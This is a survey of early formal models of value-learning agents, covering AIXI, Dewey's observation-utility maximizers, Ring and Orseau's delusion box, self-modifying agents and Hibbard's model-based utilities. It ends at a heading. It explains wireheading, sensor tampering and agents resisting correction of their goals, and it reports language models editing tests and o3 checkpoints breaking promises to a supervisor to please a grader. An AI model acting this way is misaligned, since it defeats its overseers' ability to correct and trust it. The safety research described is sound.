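# Early formal models of value-learning agents, 2011 to 2016

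## The agent models that value learning started from

Value learning is an approach to artificial intelligence (AI) in which an agent begins without a settled goal and works out what it should try to achieve from evidence, usually about what people want. Between 2011 and 2016, a small group of researchers developed the first mathematical models of such agents. The earliest models adapted an existing one, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, by changing the part that scores outcomes, so the arguments behind them are hard to follow without some idea of how AIXI works.

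### Agents, environments and histories

In this literature, an agent is anything that receives inputs and produces outputs. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003), the agent and its environment take turns. In each cycle, the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation. The sequence of actions and observations up to some time is the interaction history. A policy is a rule that picks the agent's next action for every possible history. The environment is also a rule, possibly involving chance, that produces the next observation from the history and the latest action.

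The environment can be anything from a chess opponent to the whole physical world. The model treats the whole history as the state, whereas most textbook treatments divide the environment into situations that recur. Because the history only grows, the agent never meets the same state twice, so it has to generalize from the start.

### Expected utility

The model represents a goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. An outcome can be a history, a state or a whole world, and much of the later disagreement is about which it should be. When an action has several possible outcomes, the agent multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds the results to get the action's expected utility. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility.

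In *Optimal Agents*, Hay (2005) illustrated the expected-utility sum with a pet-finding robot. Finding a turtle is worth 10, a cat 5, nothing 0, and a spider −10. One action finds the turtle with probability 0.6 and the spider with probability 0.4, for an expected utility of 6 − 4 = 2. Another finds the cat with probability 0.8, nothing with probability 0.15, and the spider with probability 0.05, for 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. The robot therefore takes the second action, even though only the first could find the turtle.

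### AIXI

Hay's robot has its probabilities from the start, but an agent in an unfamiliar world does not. Hutter found a general way to supply them. AIXI has a prior, a set of starting probabilities, that covers every environment a computer program could simulate. A program of length ℓ bits gets the weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, so each additional bit halves the weight and simpler environments count for more. As observations come in, the agent discards every program whose output contradicts them, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights. Ray Solomonoff had worked out this scheme for pure prediction, and Hutter extended it to agents that act.

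Hutter also splits each observation *o* into an ordinary part and a number *r*, the reward. If the agent's life lasts *m* cycles, then in cycle *k* AIXI takes the action

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k}\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{o_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m}\,(r_k+\dots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1\ldots o_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

(Hutter writes *y* for actions and *x* for observations.) The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs *q* that would output the observations *o*<sub>1</sub>…*o<sub>m</sub>* in response to the actions *a*<sub>1</sub>…*a<sub>m</sub>*. This gives the probability of that future, up to a constant that doesn't affect the choice. The bracket is the reward the future would bring. The alternating sums and maxima represent the environment and the agent taking turns. The sums average over the possible observations at each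 of the environment's turns, and the maxima select the best available action at each of the agent's turns. AIXI thus searches all possible futures, weights each by its probability, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

The formula adds up all future rewards, which matters when rewards are delayed. Hutter gives the example of a chess-playing agent that receives a reward only when it wins a game. If it maximized only the next reward, it would play very badly, because nearly every move brings the same immediate reward of zero.

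If some computable process generates the observations, AIXI's predictions converge on the true probabilities. But good prediction does not guarantee good action, as a small example from Hutter shows. In one environment, taking action 0 first leads to a reward of 1 in every cycle from then on, while taking action 1 first leads to 0 forever. A second environment swaps the two. No policy can do well in both, because the first action fixes all later rewards. AIXI's choice depends on which environment has the shorter program, and that depends on the programming language used to measure length (formally, the choice of universal Turing machine).

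In 2003 Hutter treated this dependence on the choice of language as slight. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that an unlucky or adversarial choice can make AIXI misbehave drastically. The paper also proved that every policy is Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. This undercut one of the original arguments for AIXI, that it is Pareto optimal. Papers from 2011 and 2012 often describe AIXI as the most intelligent agent possible, but this holds only by the standard of its own prior.

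### What an uncomputable agent can show

No computer can run AIXI, because its sum over all programs cannot be computed exactly. Hutter's bounded version, AIXI*tl*, considers only programs of at most *l* bits that take at most *t* steps per cycle, and needs computing time on the order of *t*·2<sup>*l*</sup>. Even for tiny programs of 100 bits, 2<sup>*l*</sup> is about 10<sup>30</sup>. The unbounded model ignores computing time, so decrypting a message given the public key counts as an easy problem, since the answer has a short description and the centuries needed for factoring don't matter. Computers can run rough approximations of AIXI. Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, mention one that uses random sampling and can play Pac-Man, but add that some experts doubt this is a fruitful way to reach human-level AI.

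Nobody can build AIXI, because it is incomputable. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), argue that such agents are still worth studying because only an incomputable agent is guaranteed to find the best strategy, which makes it useful for finding the limits of computable ones. AIXI also makes it easier to identify problems with goals. When a real program does something its designers did not intend, the cause may be a bad goal or a bad search. AIXI's search is ideal, so if it neglects the intended task, the fault lies in what it maximizes, and more computing power will not fix it.

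Muehlhauser and Hibbard call this kind of work "exploratory engineering", by analogy with the study of spaceflight before Sputnik. They say the original AIXI does not qualify because it is uncomputable, so they base their case on finite variants, for which they believe the same results hold. The analogy seems generous, because rocket scientists knew the physical laws that would govern their rockets, whereas nobody in 2014 knew whether advanced AI systems would maximize anything as single-mindedly as these agents do.

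*Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "The comparison with spaceflight is generous, since rocket scientists knew the laws their rockets would obey, whereas nobody in 2014 knew whether advanced AI systems would maximize anything as single-mindedly as these agents do."*

The models also leave out how an agent discovers an opportunity. Ring and Orseau assume that their agent has already explored enough to give the relevant possibility as high a probability as the argument needs. They label their results "statements" and "arguments", and offer proofs only where they can. They also point out that the usual setting unrealistically assumes that the agent exists outside its environment, which can affect it only through its observations. An environment can affect a physical computer in other ways too.

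### Reward and wireheading

Reward and utility are easy to confuse, especially since Hutter calls the sum of future rewards "utility". In the value-learning papers, a reward is a number the agent receives from outside as part of an observation, while a utility function is part of the agent's own definition, which it uses to evaluate outcomes. A reinforcement learner chooses actions to maximize the sum of the rewards it expects to observe. As Hay pointed out, it is a special case of a utility maximizer, in which the outcomes are sequences of rewards and the utility function adds them up.

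Hay contrasted the reinforcement learner with an agent that acts in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that evolves by simple rules. The agent sees and controls only a patch of the grid, but its utility function counts the gliders (small patterns that travel across the grid) on the whole of it, so the agent has to infer their number from its history. Hay saw a drawback: the agent can check its prediction of the next observation one cycle later and learn from the error, but in general it never finds out the true number of gliders. A reinforcement learner avoids this problem because it receives the quantity it maximizes directly as input.

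The same convenience is the source of wireheading, which means gaining high reward by altering the reward signal or the sensors instead of doing the intended task. The name comes from experiments in the 1950s, described by Muehlhauser and Hibbard, in which rats could press a lever to stimulate their brains' reward circuitry through a wire. The rats pressed it repeatedly, even instead of eating.

Hutter had warned by 2003 that a sufficiently intelligent agent might raise its rewards by manipulating or threatening its human teachers, and that AIXI might hack directly into its reward feedback if there were no people to manipulate. He expected AIXI not to hack its feedback, much as most people avoid hard drugs, because hacking was unlikely to help its long-term survival. This argument is weak because AIXI's formula gives survival no value except as a means to more reward, so an agent that could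 hack the signal and also keep itself running would have no reason to hold back. In 2011, Ring and Orseau reached the opposite conclusion to Hutter's.

### The utility function written by hand

If reward is so easy to subvert, the obvious alternative is to build the goal into the agent. Around 2010, people who worried about advanced AI pictured it this way by default. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) described the idea in a footnote to *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*. They set aside reinforcement learners, which might wirehead, and wrote that they had in mind a goal architecture "realized by a utility function that encodes value for states of affairs". They discuss a proposal to program what people want into this goal system before the AI improves itself beyond human control, which on the plainest reading requires somebody to write the utility function down first.

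The choice of a utility function had a precedent in Hutter's first report on AIXI, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (March 2000), which treats most facets of intelligence as the maximization of some utility function. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, justifies the choice more generally by arguing that a utility function can express any preferences that are complete (they rank every pair of outcomes) and transitive (they never run in a circle), and that it can settle cases where rules conflict.

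Writing the function was difficult. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a powerful genie that enforces, to the letter, whatever moral theory its owner supplies. It fills the universe with tiny minds that repeat a single pleasant experience when told to maximize pleasure, and painlessly kills everyone when told to minimize human suffering. These thought experiments rely on intuition to show that the known candidates fail. They don't prove that every candidate must, but nobody had a better one. Hay had said more simply in 2005 that we don't know what we want well enough to write it into a program.

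As an alternative, Hay suggested in the same talk that one could perhaps design agents that learn our utility function. He sketched the formal problem as an environment containing a second agent, whose utility function the first has to learn and implement, but he did not solve it. Daniel Dewey, who published the first of the models listed below in 2011, credits *Optimal Agents* as a precursor and dates it to 2007, although Hay's thesis of that title is from 2005. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009) was another step toward these models. It gave an AIXI-like agent a utility function over its complete sequence of perceptions instead of a sum of rewards.

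### The papers, 2011 to 2016

- 2011: Daniel Dewey, at the Singularity Institute in San Francisco (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), published *Learning What to Value*, with formulas for a reinforcement learner, an agent with one fixed utility function and an agent uncertain among many.
- 2011: Peter de Blanc, also at the Singularity Institute, asked what becomes of a goal when the agent replaces its model of the world.
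- 2011: Mark Ring, at the Swiss institute IDSIA and the University of Lugano, and Laurent Orseau, at AgroParisTech and INRA in Paris, studied agents that can rewrite their own observations. Their paper appeared in the same conference volume as Dewey's.
- 2012: Bill Hibbard, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed utility functions that the agent computes from its learned model of the environment.
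- 2014: Nick Bostrom, at the University of Oxford, discussed value learning in his book *Superintelligence*.
- 2015: Stuart Armstrong, at Oxford, wrote on agents that influence the values they are learning, and Nate Soares, at MIRI, on the problems that remain when an agent learns values from labelled examples.
- 2016: Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, at the Australian National University, modelled an agent that treats reward as evidence about a utility function.
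- 2016: Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, modelled a robot and a human who share a goal that only the human knows, building on inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of goals from behavior.

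## Reinforcement learners and observation-utility maximizers

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, starts from two agents whose formulas differ in a single term. Both agents, like AIXI, maximize an expected score. Write *h*<sub>1:*m*</sub> for the complete interaction history up to the last cycle *m*, and *h*<sub>&lt;*k*</sub> for the part before cycle *k*. In cycle *k* the reinforcement learner takes the action

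$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k,\,a_{k+1},\,o_{k+1},\ldots,\,a_m,\,o_m}(r_k+\dots+r_m)\;P(h_{1:m}\mid h_{<k}\,a_k)\qquad(1)$$

and the observation-utility maximizer takes

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k,\,a_{k+1},\,o_{k+1},\ldots,\,a_m,\,o_m}U(h_{1:m})\;P(h_{1:m}\mid h_{<k}\,a_k)\qquad(2)$$

Here *P* is the probability that the complete history is *h*<sub>1:*m*</sub>, given what has happened so far and the action under consideration. Formula 1 scores a history by its rewards, while formula 2 uses *U*, a fixed function that the designers write into the agent. *U* takes the whole history as input, including the agent's own actions. If *U* is the sum of the rewards, formula 2 reduces to formula 1, which is Hay's special case.

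Tyler (2011), in a newsgroup thread also titled *Learning What to Value*, gave an example in which the two kinds of agent can choose differently. An agent has met situation A twice and situation B twice. Action D earned a reward of 1 both times the agent tried it, and action E earned 3 both times. The agent then meets A again. A reinforcement learner will most likely choose E, which has earned more reward so far. An observation-utility maximizer may choose D, if its designers wrote a *U* that ranks D above E in situation A.

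### Agents that their environment can alter

AIXI's formula maximizes over every later action because it assumes that the agent will still be there to choose the best one. Dewey's formulas maximize only over the present action. They sum over the agent's later actions along with its observations, treating both as things to be predicted.

Dewey used the term "agent implementation" for a physical machine that computes an agent's function as long as nothing in its environment interferes. A power failure, a programmer or the machine's own robot arm can interfere. The machine may then compute a different function or none, so its later actions may differ from those the original function would choose. An agent that leaves this out of its predictions could take its own computer apart for the metal. Muehlhauser and Helm raised a related concern that the reinforcement learners of their day might never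 become superintelligent, because such an agent has no model of itself and so cannot protect or improve its own hardware.

Dewey did not say how to compute *P*. This omission matters because the formulas describe an agent that can already predict what will happen to its own machinery, without explaining how it would learn to do so.

A second reason physical machines matter to the argument against reinforcement learning is that a capable agent can act on whatever gives it rewards. In a textbook problem, the designers define the environment, including the rule that assigns rewards. If the rule rewards only winning at chess, the agent can get reward only by winning at chess. In the real world, the rewards come from a program running on a computer or a person with a button.

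### Dewey's case against reinforcement learning

The argument starts from the premise that a reinforcement learner's final goal, the thing it pursues for its own sake, is the reward it observes. This is true by definition for an agent that actually follows formula 1.

A reinforcement learner can therefore pursue human goals only as a means to reward. Hutter's chess player plays well only because winning brings reward. Its designers wanted good chess, so they set up the environment to reward it, but the agent's own goal is to maximize reward and doesn't refer to chess.

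The next premise is that greater intelligence makes it easier to get the reward without doing the task. A weak chess program can raise its reward only by playing better. A stronger one might find an opponent who loses on purpose, or a bug in the program that records the results. A much stronger one might take over the machine that sends the reward. Each of these exploits scores at least as well under formula 1 as an honest win, and some score far better because the rewards keep coming.

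Dewey concluded that agents built on reinforcement learning will often pursue goals that conflict with people's. Even careful reward design won't make such an agent serve human goals on its own. Its designers have to keep enforcing the connection between task and reward, because the agent gains whenever that connection breaks.

Dewey's argument depends mostly on his premise about intelligence, which is empirical. Defences against wireheading can also improve. Curt Welch, who replied to Tyler in the newsgroup, agreed with Dewey about reward but pictured an arms race in which intelligence keeps growing only while the protections stay ahead of it. He also imagined a machine whose reward value is so tied to its other parts that tampering with it would destroy the machine first. Nobody in the exchange offered a way to tell whether the protections would stay ahead. Even if Dewey is right that more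 capable agents are more likely to cheat, he doesn't estimate how capable an agent must be before cheating becomes easier than working, and a reinforcement learner can be perfectly useful until then.

### Why the agent would keep its utility function

An observation-utility maximizer is a physical machine that stores *U*, so it could presumably overwrite *U* with a function that gives every history the top score. Dewey argued that it has no reason to, because it compares futures using its current *U*. If it replaced *U* with something easier to satisfy, nobody would be working on the original goal any more, so the current *U* gives that future a low score.

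Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that, for roughly this reason, any sufficiently intelligent system will protect its goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when the argument holds. In their model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the utility function (or the whole policy) that the agent will use from the next step on. An agent that doesn't want to change selects the one it already has. Each step now has its own utility between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, also between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight.

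They then define three agents that differ in how they value an action *a* after a history *h*. In the definitions, *u* is the present utility function, *u*′ is the utility function the action selects, π is the policy under evaluation, and π′ is the policy the agent will actually have after the change. *V* is the value of everything that comes later.

$$\text{hedonistic:}\quad Q(ha)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,u'(hao)+\gamma V^{\pi}(hao)\,\big]$$

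$$\text{ignorant:}\quad Q(ha)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,u(hao)+\gamma V^{\pi}(hao)\,\big]$$

$$\text{realistic:}\quad Q(ha)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,u(hao)+\gamma V^{\pi'}(hao)\,\big]$$

The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have at that step. The ignorant agent uses its present utility function but predicts the future as if its policy could not change. The realistic agent also uses its present function, but it predicts what its modified self would do.

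Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. The interface has a bug, and by typing a certain command the agent can set its own utility function to the constant 1. Some invented numbers show what each agent makes of this. Let γ be 0.9, so that a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Suppose that good chess earns 0.5 per step on average, for a total of 5, and that an agent with a constant utility function, which has no reason to prefer one move to another, would earn 0.1 per step by the original standard, for a total of 1. Counting from the step after the command:

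| Agent | Value of leaving *u* alone | Value of setting *u* to 1 | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | rewrites its utility function |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | either, since it sees no difference |
| Realistic | 5 | 1 | keeps its utility function |

The theorems establish the same results without the invented numbers. For the hedonistic agent, a policy that always selects the constant 1 achieves the highest possible value, so it is optimal in every environment. For the ignorant agent, two policies that differ only in a self-modification have exactly the same value. The ignorant agent has no incentive to damage itself, but it may do so by accident, for instance by destroying its own circuitry while pursuing another goal.

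For the realistic agent, Everitt and colleagues prove that if the first policy is optimal, every policy the agent later switches to also chooses optimal actions by the original utility function. The proof is by contradiction. If an optimal agent adopted a successor policy that would act badly after some observation, the switch would lower expected utility, because every observation has some probability of occurring. Keeping the old policy would then have been strictly better, so the agent could not have been optimal. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own choices lead to, so a successor may contain terrible instructions for situations that will never come up.

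Hibbard had an earlier result of this kind, but he proved only that *some* optimal policy never modifies itself. That is also true of the ignorant agent, which can still modify itself disastrously without expecting to lose any utility, so his result was too weak to distinguish the safe design from the unsafe one.

Dewey's observation-utility maximizer is a realistic agent if *P* is good enough. Formula 2 scores every future with the present *U* and predicts later actions instead of assuming them. If *P* wrongly predicted that the machine would keep following formula 2 whatever happened to it, the agent would be an ignorant one. So Dewey's claim that the agent won't rewrite *U* requires both a fixed *U* for judging futures and accurate predictions about the agent itself, but his formula supplies only the fixed *U*.

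### Where the guarantee runs out

Everitt and colleagues concede that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since they measure performance by the same original utility function that the agent maximizes. They also assume that the agent knows what each self-modification would do, and that neither its beliefs nor its utilities depend on which modifications it has made. The second assumption rules out an environment that reacts to self-modification, though real developers would presumably intervene if they noticed their system editing its own goals.

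The result also covers only the utility function and the policy. The chess agent will leave its utility function alone, but it might still alter the chess program so that it reports a lost game as a win. Papers by Hibbard and by Ring and Orseau address this problem of sensor tampering.

If the designers made a mistake in the original utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it, for the same reason that it won't make the change itself. Everitt and colleagues list this as the main risk of the realistic design, and give exploration as another case. Designers often make an agent occasionally try random actions so that it doesn't settle on a wrong picture of the world. Random actions usually lower expected utility, so a realistic agent may modify itself to stop taking them.

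Formula 2 looks ahead to a fixed last cycle *m*. A real program can't search that far, so the natural shortcut is to look only *N* steps ahead. *Value learners and wireheading*, an essay on Dewey's formalism, points out that this shortcut brings back the motive for self-modification. The agent now cares about the next *N* steps, but at the next step it will care about a window that ends one step later, which is a change from its current goal. It would therefore prefer a successor that looks *N* − 1 steps ahead, then *N* − 2, and so on.

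The essay compares this agent to a hedonist who only cares about the next three years. He takes out a loan due in three years and plans to spend it all on pleasure. Then he realizes that in two years he will be worrying about repayment, which will spoil the fun, so his best plan includes a way to stop his later self from worrying. The exact formula avoids this problem because its end point is fixed, and Everitt and colleagues' agents avoid it because a constant discount factor never changes the relative weight of two future steps. Game-playing programs commonly use a moving window, so neither protection applies to them. The essay suggests that the problem should be avoidable but gives no general method. The theorem therefore applies to ideal agents and doesn't automatically carry over to the approximations that people could build.

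### Does the class exclude anything?

Dewey admitted in a draft passage, which Tyler quoted in the newsgroup, that he would have liked to describe how observation-utility maximizers (then called O-maximizers) typically behave, as he had done for reinforcement learners. He couldn't, because "any agents can be written in O-maximizer form".

For any agent, we can construct a utility function that its behavior maximizes. If the agent always turns left, let *U* be 1 for every history in which it turned left each time, and 0 for every other history. An agent that maximizes this *U* always turns left. The same construction works for an agent that wireheads, or one that does nothing. Everitt and colleagues also use it to show that any change of policy can be achieved by a change of utility function. So we can't predict anything about a machine's behavior from knowing only that it is an observation-utility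 maximizer.

The point is correct, but it weakens Dewey's argument less than it seems to. Dewey's complaint was that reinforcement learners have a typical behavior and that it is bad. Tyler read the draft as making only the modest claim that observation-utility maximizers need not share that behavior, since if any agent can avoid wireheading, some observation-utility maximizer can. That claim is about what designers are free to choose, and the construction doesn't contradict it. But the construction doesn't help designers choose either, because they must already know what the left-turner would do to work out its *U*. The whole difficulty is then to find a *U* that describes something people want.

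Welch replied that the trick works equally well for rewards. A reinforcement learner that receives a reward of 1 whenever it does what the left-turner would do, and 0 otherwise, will turn left too. He is right in theory, but in the physical world something has to deliver the reward, and a capable agent may find a way to get it without turning left.

### Is every real machine a reward maximizer?

Welch's main objection was about hardware. Any machine that follows formula 2 must contain one part that calculates the expected value and another that picks actions to maximize the result. He saw no difference between the first part and a source of reward. A sufficiently intelligent machine will discover that it can tamper with that part, whether one counts the part as agent or environment, so Dewey's argument against reinforcement learners applies again.

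Hibbard made a similar point with algebra. If every reward except the last is zero, and the last equals the expected utility of the whole history, the reinforcement learner behaves exactly like the utility maximizer.

Dewey answered both of them online. He told Hibbard that rewards are observations, which come from the environment, so an agent whose rewards are defined to equal a formula is not a reinforcement learner. He told Welch that a reinforcement learner tries to predict, and may manipulate, what its rewarder will do tomorrow, whereas an observation-utility maximizer uses its present *U* to evaluate tomorrow's events. It does not try to bring about a world that it will then rate highly.

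Everitt and colleagues' distinction, published five years later, clarifies the disagreement between Welch and Dewey. Welch's machine is hedonistic because it picks actions that will make its calculator show a high value. Dewey's machine is realistic because it uses its calculator now to evaluate predicted futures. Engineers could build either, so Welch was wrong that every implementation must be hedonistic. But he was right that formula 2 doesn't determine which kind they have built.

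### Does training with reward produce an agent that wants reward?

In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argued against applying Dewey's first premise to most modern reinforcement learning. The premise is true of an agent that follows formula 1, but most modern systems don't implement that formula. Instead, when an episode earns a high reward, the training algorithm adjusts a neural network's weights to make the actions in that episode more likely. The network may never receive the reward as an input. Reward determines which computations in the network grow stronger, and those computations need not represent reward.

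Some cases fit this picture. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. Critics have pointed out, however, that simple training rules can produce networks that plan internally, and such a network could come to plan for reward even though the training rule contains no planning. Turner's argument shows that training does not guarantee an agent that wants reward, but it cannot rule out that outcome.

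By 2025 language models were often caught cheating on their tasks, for instance by editing the tests meant to check their code. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner denied that this refutes him, since a model can exploit a badly specified task without caring about reward as such. A commenter on the essay takes a position in between. He or she doubts that o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, would short-circuit its own reward if it could, but thinks that in certain coding contexts it wants to "solve the task", where tampering with the tests counts as solving it. The commenter adds that this could make reinforcement learning unsafe for much the same reasons as a pure desire for reward.

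Behavior alone can't settle the question as long as the grader (the automated process that scores a model's outputs) rewards what the developers intended, so Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what models believed about the grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. For the other copy, they swapped the two preferences. Each copy then received a coding task and had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but it could complete the task only by breaking the promise. A checkpoint from late in o3's reinforcement learning broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For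 an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

The same method gave similar results on harmless coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding evaluations, o3 checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader during training, while their choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on unit tests. On one style choice, the average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

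This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a model sensitive to what its grader thinks, and it counts against any reading of Turner that implies this shouldn't happen. But the trend over training comes from a single run of one model family, the o3 checkpoints had received no safety training, and most of the tasks were short. The experiment also measures sensitivity to beliefs about the grader, which doesn't establish Dewey's premise that reward is the final goal. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking whether it values the grader's approval for its own sake or seeks approval to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification. Only the first kind fits formula 1, and the two behave alike as long as the grader has power over them.

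## Utility functions over a learned model of the world

An agent that protects its utility function *U* may still tamper with its sensors, and two papers from the same 2011 conference seem to disagree about how it would behave. In *Learning What to Value*, Dewey argued that the interaction history contains evidence of tampering, so a properly designed *U* can discount what the sensors report afterwards. Ring and Orseau argued that several quite different agents will falsify their own observations if they can, including one that has a goal and receives no reward.

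### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau use the name "delusion box" for any mechanism that lets an agent change its observations before they reach it. They divide the environment into the box and an inner environment, which is the rest of the world. Each action consists of an ordinary action, which goes to the inner environment, and a program *d*, which goes to the box. The inner environment returns an observation *o*<sup>e</sup>, and the agent receives *d*(*o*<sup>e</sup>). At first *d* changes nothing. Later the agent can replace it with a program that makes a failure look like a success, or one that outputs the same message whatever happens in the world.

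The inner environment doesn't receive *d* as input, so nothing in the world reacts to the cheating. At the start, the agent doesn't know that the box exists or that its own actions have two parts. *P*(DB), the probability it gives to the box's existence, rises as it explores.

All four agents that Ring and Orseau put in this environment choose actions much as AIXI does, but they differ in the utility they assign at each step and in how they weight future steps.

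The reinforcement learner's utility is its latest reward, a number between 0 and 1, and it weights the next *m* steps equally. With the box, it can replace every reward with 1. Let *r̄* be the average reward it expects without the box. Using the box is then worth at least *P*(DB) per step. Not using it is worth at most *P*(DB)·*r̄* + (1 − *P*(DB)), which assumes perfect rewards if there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time *P*(DB) exceeds 1/(2 − *r̄*). If it expects to average 0.5 without the box, this threshold is about 67%. If it expects to average 0.9, the threshold is about 91%, so a higher expected reward can delay the switch but not prevent it. According to *Delusion Box*, a wiki entry on the idea, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

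The goal-seeking agent has no such channel. It gets a utility of 1 when it reaches its goal and 0 at every other time, and each step of delay halves the value of success. Its goal is a test on the sequence of observations so far, and some shortest string of observations passes that test. If the string takes *n* steps to display and honest work takes *l* steps, the box is worth more than *P*(DB)·2<sup>−*n*</sup>, while honest work is worth 2<sup>−*l*</sup>. The agent will cheat once *P*(DB) exceeds 2<sup>*n*−*l*</sup>. Suppose a robot needs ten steps to fetch a package, and three camera frames of a package on the desk would pass the test. The threshold is then 2<sup>−7</sup>, which is less than 1%. Because this agent discounts delayed success so steeply, it may use the box on far weaker evidence than the reinforcement learner needs.

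An agent can forge more than its reward signal. The goal-seeking agent tests whether it has reached its goal using only its observations, and the delusion box controls all of its future observations. The box can therefore produce any observation the agent could have obtained by working toward its goal in the environment, and usually sooner.

The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. Each error rules out at least half the prior weight of the environments it still considers possible, so the number of errors it makes while learning something is roughly the negative logarithm of that thing's prior probability. The environments that contain a delusion box are together more probable than the true environment alone. If, for illustration, the whole class had a prior probability of 2<sup>−20</sup> and the true environment 2<sup>−1000</sup>,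 the agent would make about 20 errors before it was convinced that there is a box and about 1,000 before it learned how the world works. So it finds the box first and programs it to show something predictable, such as an endless row of zeros.

Only the knowledge-seeking agent resists the delusion box. It tries to rule out as many environments as possible by some distant time, so its utility is −ρ(*h*), where ρ(*h*) is the total prior weight of the environments that still fit the history. Using the box doesn't help it do this, because the agent already knows what its own program will display. Every environment with a delusion box fits that display equally well, so the remaining weight can't fall below the combined weight of those environments. To reduce it further, the agent has to look at the inner environment. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version of the agent that already knows the true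 environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Such an agent seems unsuitable for most purposes, since an agent whose only goal is to learn has no reason to do other tasks, such as fetching a package.

### Deluded agents still need the outside world

In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and rewrite the agent's code, and they argue that an agent sitting in a delusion box is not harmless.

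In the simplest case, the environment can replace a reinforcement learner with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to show a reward of 0. The original agent has programmed the box to show 1, so it receives full reward for exactly as long as its code survives. Its optimal behavior is therefore that of an agent whose only goal is survival. It can still observe the world, because it needs to forge only the reward and not the rest of each observation.

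Goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents are worse off because they generally have to replace their whole observation, which leaves them unable to see threats. A goal-seeking agent might first look for a safe state in which to use the box, which Ring and Orseau suggest it could reach by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. Survival then becomes a way to keep receiving hacked rewards, whereas Hutter had expected it to keep AIXI from hacking its feedback.

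### What "properly designed" has to mean

The two papers are consistent because their utility functions take different inputs. Ring and Orseau's goal test takes only observations, while Dewey's *U* also takes the agent's actions, and the program *d* is part of an action. The observations can be identical in a history where the robot delivers the package and one where it programs the box to show a delivered package. The goal test must then give both histories the same score, but *U* can give the second one zero because the actions differ.

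So a utility function can protect the agent from the box if it depends on the whole history, but not if it depends only on observations. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) states that a safe function exists if some deterministic policy reliably performs the task. The function can then give reward only as long as the agent has followed that policy. In one of the paper's examples, an agent on a small grid has to push a diamond into a goal area, and the safe function rewards it for taking one step up, then moving right, then stopping.

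Everitt and colleagues concede that nobody would use such a function, since programming the policy directly would be easier. Designers would already have to know the right behavior, as they would with the utility function built for the agent that always turns left. Dewey's claim is correct, but most of the work is in making the function "properly designed". It has to recognize tampering without a list of every action that counts as tampering, in a world where the agent still has to discover whether there is a box.

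### Hibbard's two steps

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposed that an agent first infer a model of its environment from its history, and then compute utility from the variables in that model. He used his dogs as an example. He couldn't see them as he wrote, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged them reasonably happy. He cared about the dogs as his mental model represented them. A film on television would not mislead him about them, because he would use it to update his model of a make-believe world.

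Formally, each candidate model *q* is a program that may include chance steps. The agent picks the one with the highest value of *P*(*h* | *q*)ρ(*q*), which favors models that explain the history well and have short programs. Call the winner *q*<sub>0</sub>. A run of *q*<sub>0</sub> passes through a sequence of internal states *z*, which the agent can't see directly, so it averages over the possibilities:

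$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q_0)\;u_{q_0}(h,z)$$

Here *u*<sub>*q*<sub>0</sub></sub>(*h*, *z*) is the utility the agent would assign if it knew that the internal states were *z*.

The result *u*(*h*) is still a function of actions and observations, so Hibbard's agent belongs to Dewey's class of observation-utility maximizers. Hibbard added a method for constructing *U*. The model estimates what a history implies about the world, accounting for what the agent's own actions did to its sensors. If the agent learns what the delusion box does, designers don't have to write a rule against using it.

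### An example with Boolean variables

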